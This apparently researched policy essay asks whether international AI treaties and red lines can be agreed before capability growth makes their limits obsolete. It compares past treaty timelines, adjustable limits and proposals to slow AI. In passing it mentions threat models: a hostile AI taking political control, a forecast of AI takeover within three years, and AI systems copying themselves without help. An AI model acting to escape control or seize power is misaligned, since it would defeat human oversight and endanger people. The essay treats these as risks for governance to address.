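What a capability limit allows also depends on the test. When METR replaced some of its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. A three-hour limit would have allowed GPT-5 under the old test and banned it under the new one. Testing takes staff, too. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new results, warns that METR may skip some models because its capacity is limited, but an inspectorate could not skip any.

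Many proposals therefore limit the computation used to train a model, which is easier to measure. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that such a limit would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models trained within it. If researchers halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a limit fixed at the start of 54 months of talks would, by the end, allow systems that had originally needed 23 times the limit.

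Technical terms also become outdated. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* divides AI training into an initial stage and later refinement, but AlphaGo, a leading system of 2016, doesn't fit those categories neatly, according to one of the draft's notes.

Red lines on how people use AI are much less affected by this pace. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons contains no threshold, so it would mean the same after thirteen doublings as it does today. The temptation to break it might grow as AI systems got better at the job, but nobody would have to rewrite the text.

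### Time needed and time available

Suppose states did more than Guterres asked and adopted a mandate to negotiate red lines by November 2027. The table applies the time each older treaty took to go from mandate to entry into force, counting the landmine treaty from Axworthy's challenge instead.

| If the talks went like those on | Years to entry into force | Treaty in force | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 4 months |
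|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | 2.4 | Spring 2030 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| Ozone | 3.8 | Autumn 2031 | 6.5 | 11.4 |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | 4.3 | Early 2032 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| Chemical weapons | 13.0 | Late 2040 | 22.3 | 39.0 |

Whether 2030 or 2032 is soon enough depends on when a prohibition stops being able to prevent the harm. A 2023 follow-up to Guest's forecast tried to estimate this for an agreement between the United States, its allies and China to restrict dangerous training. It concluded that there was at least a 40 per cent chance of enough time. The time needed had four parts:

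1. Policymakers become alarmed enough for drastic measures to be possible. The author gave this a 60 per cent chance of happening by 2026.
2. Governments negotiate for about four years, which was Guest's figure.
3. The agreement takes legal effect within about six months.
4. Inspections start to work six to twelve months later.

The time available would run out when the first of three events happened. AI might stop needing large amounts of hardware, making chip controls ineffective. A hostile AI might take political control. Or the economy might come to depend on AI so heavily that restricting it would do too much economic damage, which is the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma. The author thought the third event was likely and might happen about two years before "transformative AI", meaning software that could raise world economic growth above 20 per cent a year.

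The author expected alarm in 2026 to come from serious incidents, large jumps in capability and influential people calling for urgent measures. All three have happened. AI agents have broken into real systems, OpenAI has released GPT-6, and the heads of several AI companies have called for stricter rules. The alarm itself is harder to find. Trump agreed to an incident channel with China in September, but in November he was still warning that regulation could hamper innovation. The author seems to have been right about the causes and too hopeful about their effect, at least in Washington, although the 60 per cent forecast allowed for that.

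If we generously date the alarm to autumn 2026, the remaining steps would end between autumn 2031 and spring 2032. The agreement would then be in time only if transformative AI arrived in late 2033 or later. The author relied on a review of forecasts with a median of 2045, which would leave about a decade to spare. The 40 per cent figure therefore depended much more on slow progress in AI than on fast diplomacy.

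Many people now expect a shorter wait. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from early 2026, gives a median estimate of three years until artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, said in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If either is right, even a treaty negotiated as quickly as the landmine ban would probably come too late.

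Other evidence suggests slower progress. The same forum post predicts that the doubling will slow in 2026 or 2027, because part of the recent speed came from a rapid increase in the share of computation spent on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, and that share cannot keep rising so fast. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The better model achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, which suggests that AI was still some way from doing the most original research alone. A system that excels at software may also remain unable to do the many physical and social tasks that a takeover might require.

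The slower forecasts deserve somewhat less weight because recent predictions have mostly been too low. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI capabilities and revenue and found that almost everyone had expected too little. But his results are weaker evidence about when AI will become dangerous.

The deadline also differs between red lines. A ban on autonomous cyberattacks is arguably late already, given this year's incidents. A ban on AI control of nuclear launches is in time as long as no government has handed over that control. Asking whether "an AI treaty" will arrive in time hides these differences, and a package covering every danger would be delayed by whichever part took longest to negotiate.

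### Agreements designed to be fast or adjustable

One remedy is a framework convention, which states can adopt before they know exactly what to limit. *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?* (Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester, 2011) urged states to negotiate one as soon as possible, so that official rules could adapt as knowledge improved. In published replies, Lynn Bergeson questioned whether the time was right, and David Rejeski worried about competitive pressure and government inaction. There is still no such convention fifteen years later.

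Finke doubts that the ozone model suits AI. Governments could leave limits out of the Vienna Convention because ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear. The protocol followed two and a half years later, enough time at the rates above for AI capability to double four to seven times. Finke would have governments limit AI at once and work out later when to relax the limits. This would deal with the danger sooner, but governments would have to start with the hardest argument, which they couldn't settle at Vienna.

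*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes limits that could be adjusted much faster than those in the ozone treaty, whose first adjustments took more than eight months to bind the parties. The head of a new international agency could change the limits on computation immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would last 30 days, after which a council of 15 states would have to approve it. If the council could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a simple majority would decide. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat but no veto.

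That would be fast enough for almost any rate of progress, but it would be hard to get governments to accept it. The United States and China would have to let an official, and then a majority of other countries, restrict their most valuable industry overnight. The United States objects even to a UN panel that only writes reports. The procedure also wouldn't shorten the wait for the treaty itself, and a single objection could still block changes to the treaty's main articles.

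An end date might make governments less afraid of a bad bargain. In Bearce and colleagues' sample, agreements without one took about twice as long to negotiate. Finke recommends a five-year limit on training, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for lifting it. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or let it lapse. After an extraordinary event, any state could leave with four months' notice. That is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a large AI data centre.

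Finke acknowledges that a fixed date has no connection to whether AI has become safe. Developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend the final year preparing to race ahead, and everyone with an interest in the outcome would know when to lobby. The short notice period is also a problem, because the other parties have little reason to rely on an agreement that a great power can leave within four months.

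Informal deals and deals between two powers avoid most of the procedure, because fewer governments have to agree and a political commitment needs no ratification. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme took effect about six months after the parties finished it, whereas the chemical weapons treaty took more than four and a half years. Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI in one meeting, but its meaning is still unclear, and a future president could easily drop it. These arrangements are probably the only ones that could be in place within a year, so they make sense for urgent and simple prohibitions, and as a stopgap while negotiators work on a firmer agreement.

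A treaty can also prohibit an outcome, whatever technique produces it. The same draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No advance in algorithms would make that definition obsolete, just as the chemical weapons treaty's focus on purpose covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. But inspectors can't test whether a system meets the definition until someone has built it. The draft therefore relies on numerical limits on chips and computation, set two articles later, and treats unauthorised work above them as an attempt to build superintelligence. Those limits still go out of date.

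Finke considers bans on narrower abilities, such as an AI system copying itself without help or carrying out cyberattacks of a certain severity. These abilities would be easier to test for, and the bans might never need relaxing. However, nobody has yet defined levels of ability that a determined developer could not get around.

Even a ban on an outcome can become outdated. In 1958 the US Congress prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in animals, believing such substances were rare. Scientists then found that perhaps half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts blocked them, and Congress did not fix the law until 1996.

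### Slowing AI to gain time

All of these remedies are meant to speed up the law. The alternative is to slow down the technology. Scholars of the pacing problem tended to dismiss that idea in 2011, because states had rarely held back anything with great economic or military value, but it has more support now. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, though not asking for a slowdown itself.

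Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September by calling for one, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. In November Amodei outlined American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

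If a much stronger model appeared every six months, and the full 90-day wait were added each time, the interval would grow to about nine months. A 54-month negotiation would then span six generations of models instead of nine. That would help, but six generations would still be enough to make most technical limits obsolete. The government's power to block training could matter more, because a block has no fixed length.

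David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He was accusing established companies of wanting rules that newer competitors would struggle to meet. Anthropic has an interest in such rules, and testing requirements often favour large firms. But the wait and the power to block training would mainly affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, so self-interest is at best a partial explanation. People who want to ban superintelligence complain instead that the plan does too little, since Amodei opposes a general pause.

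Competition is a more serious obstacle than either objection. Dasdan argues that AI development can be a trap in which each developer gains by going faster whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone slowed down. He points to the war in Ukraine, where both sides rapidly expanded their production and use of drones while diplomats were discussing limits on autonomous weapons. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. A slowdown would give diplomats more time to reach an agreement, but it might not last without one.

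A national law could break that circle for a while, because the United States could pass one without waiting for other countries. But it would bind only companies under American jurisdiction, and Finke estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. If Chinese developers kept to their present pace, a 90-day wait for each generation of models would use up the American lead by the third generation.
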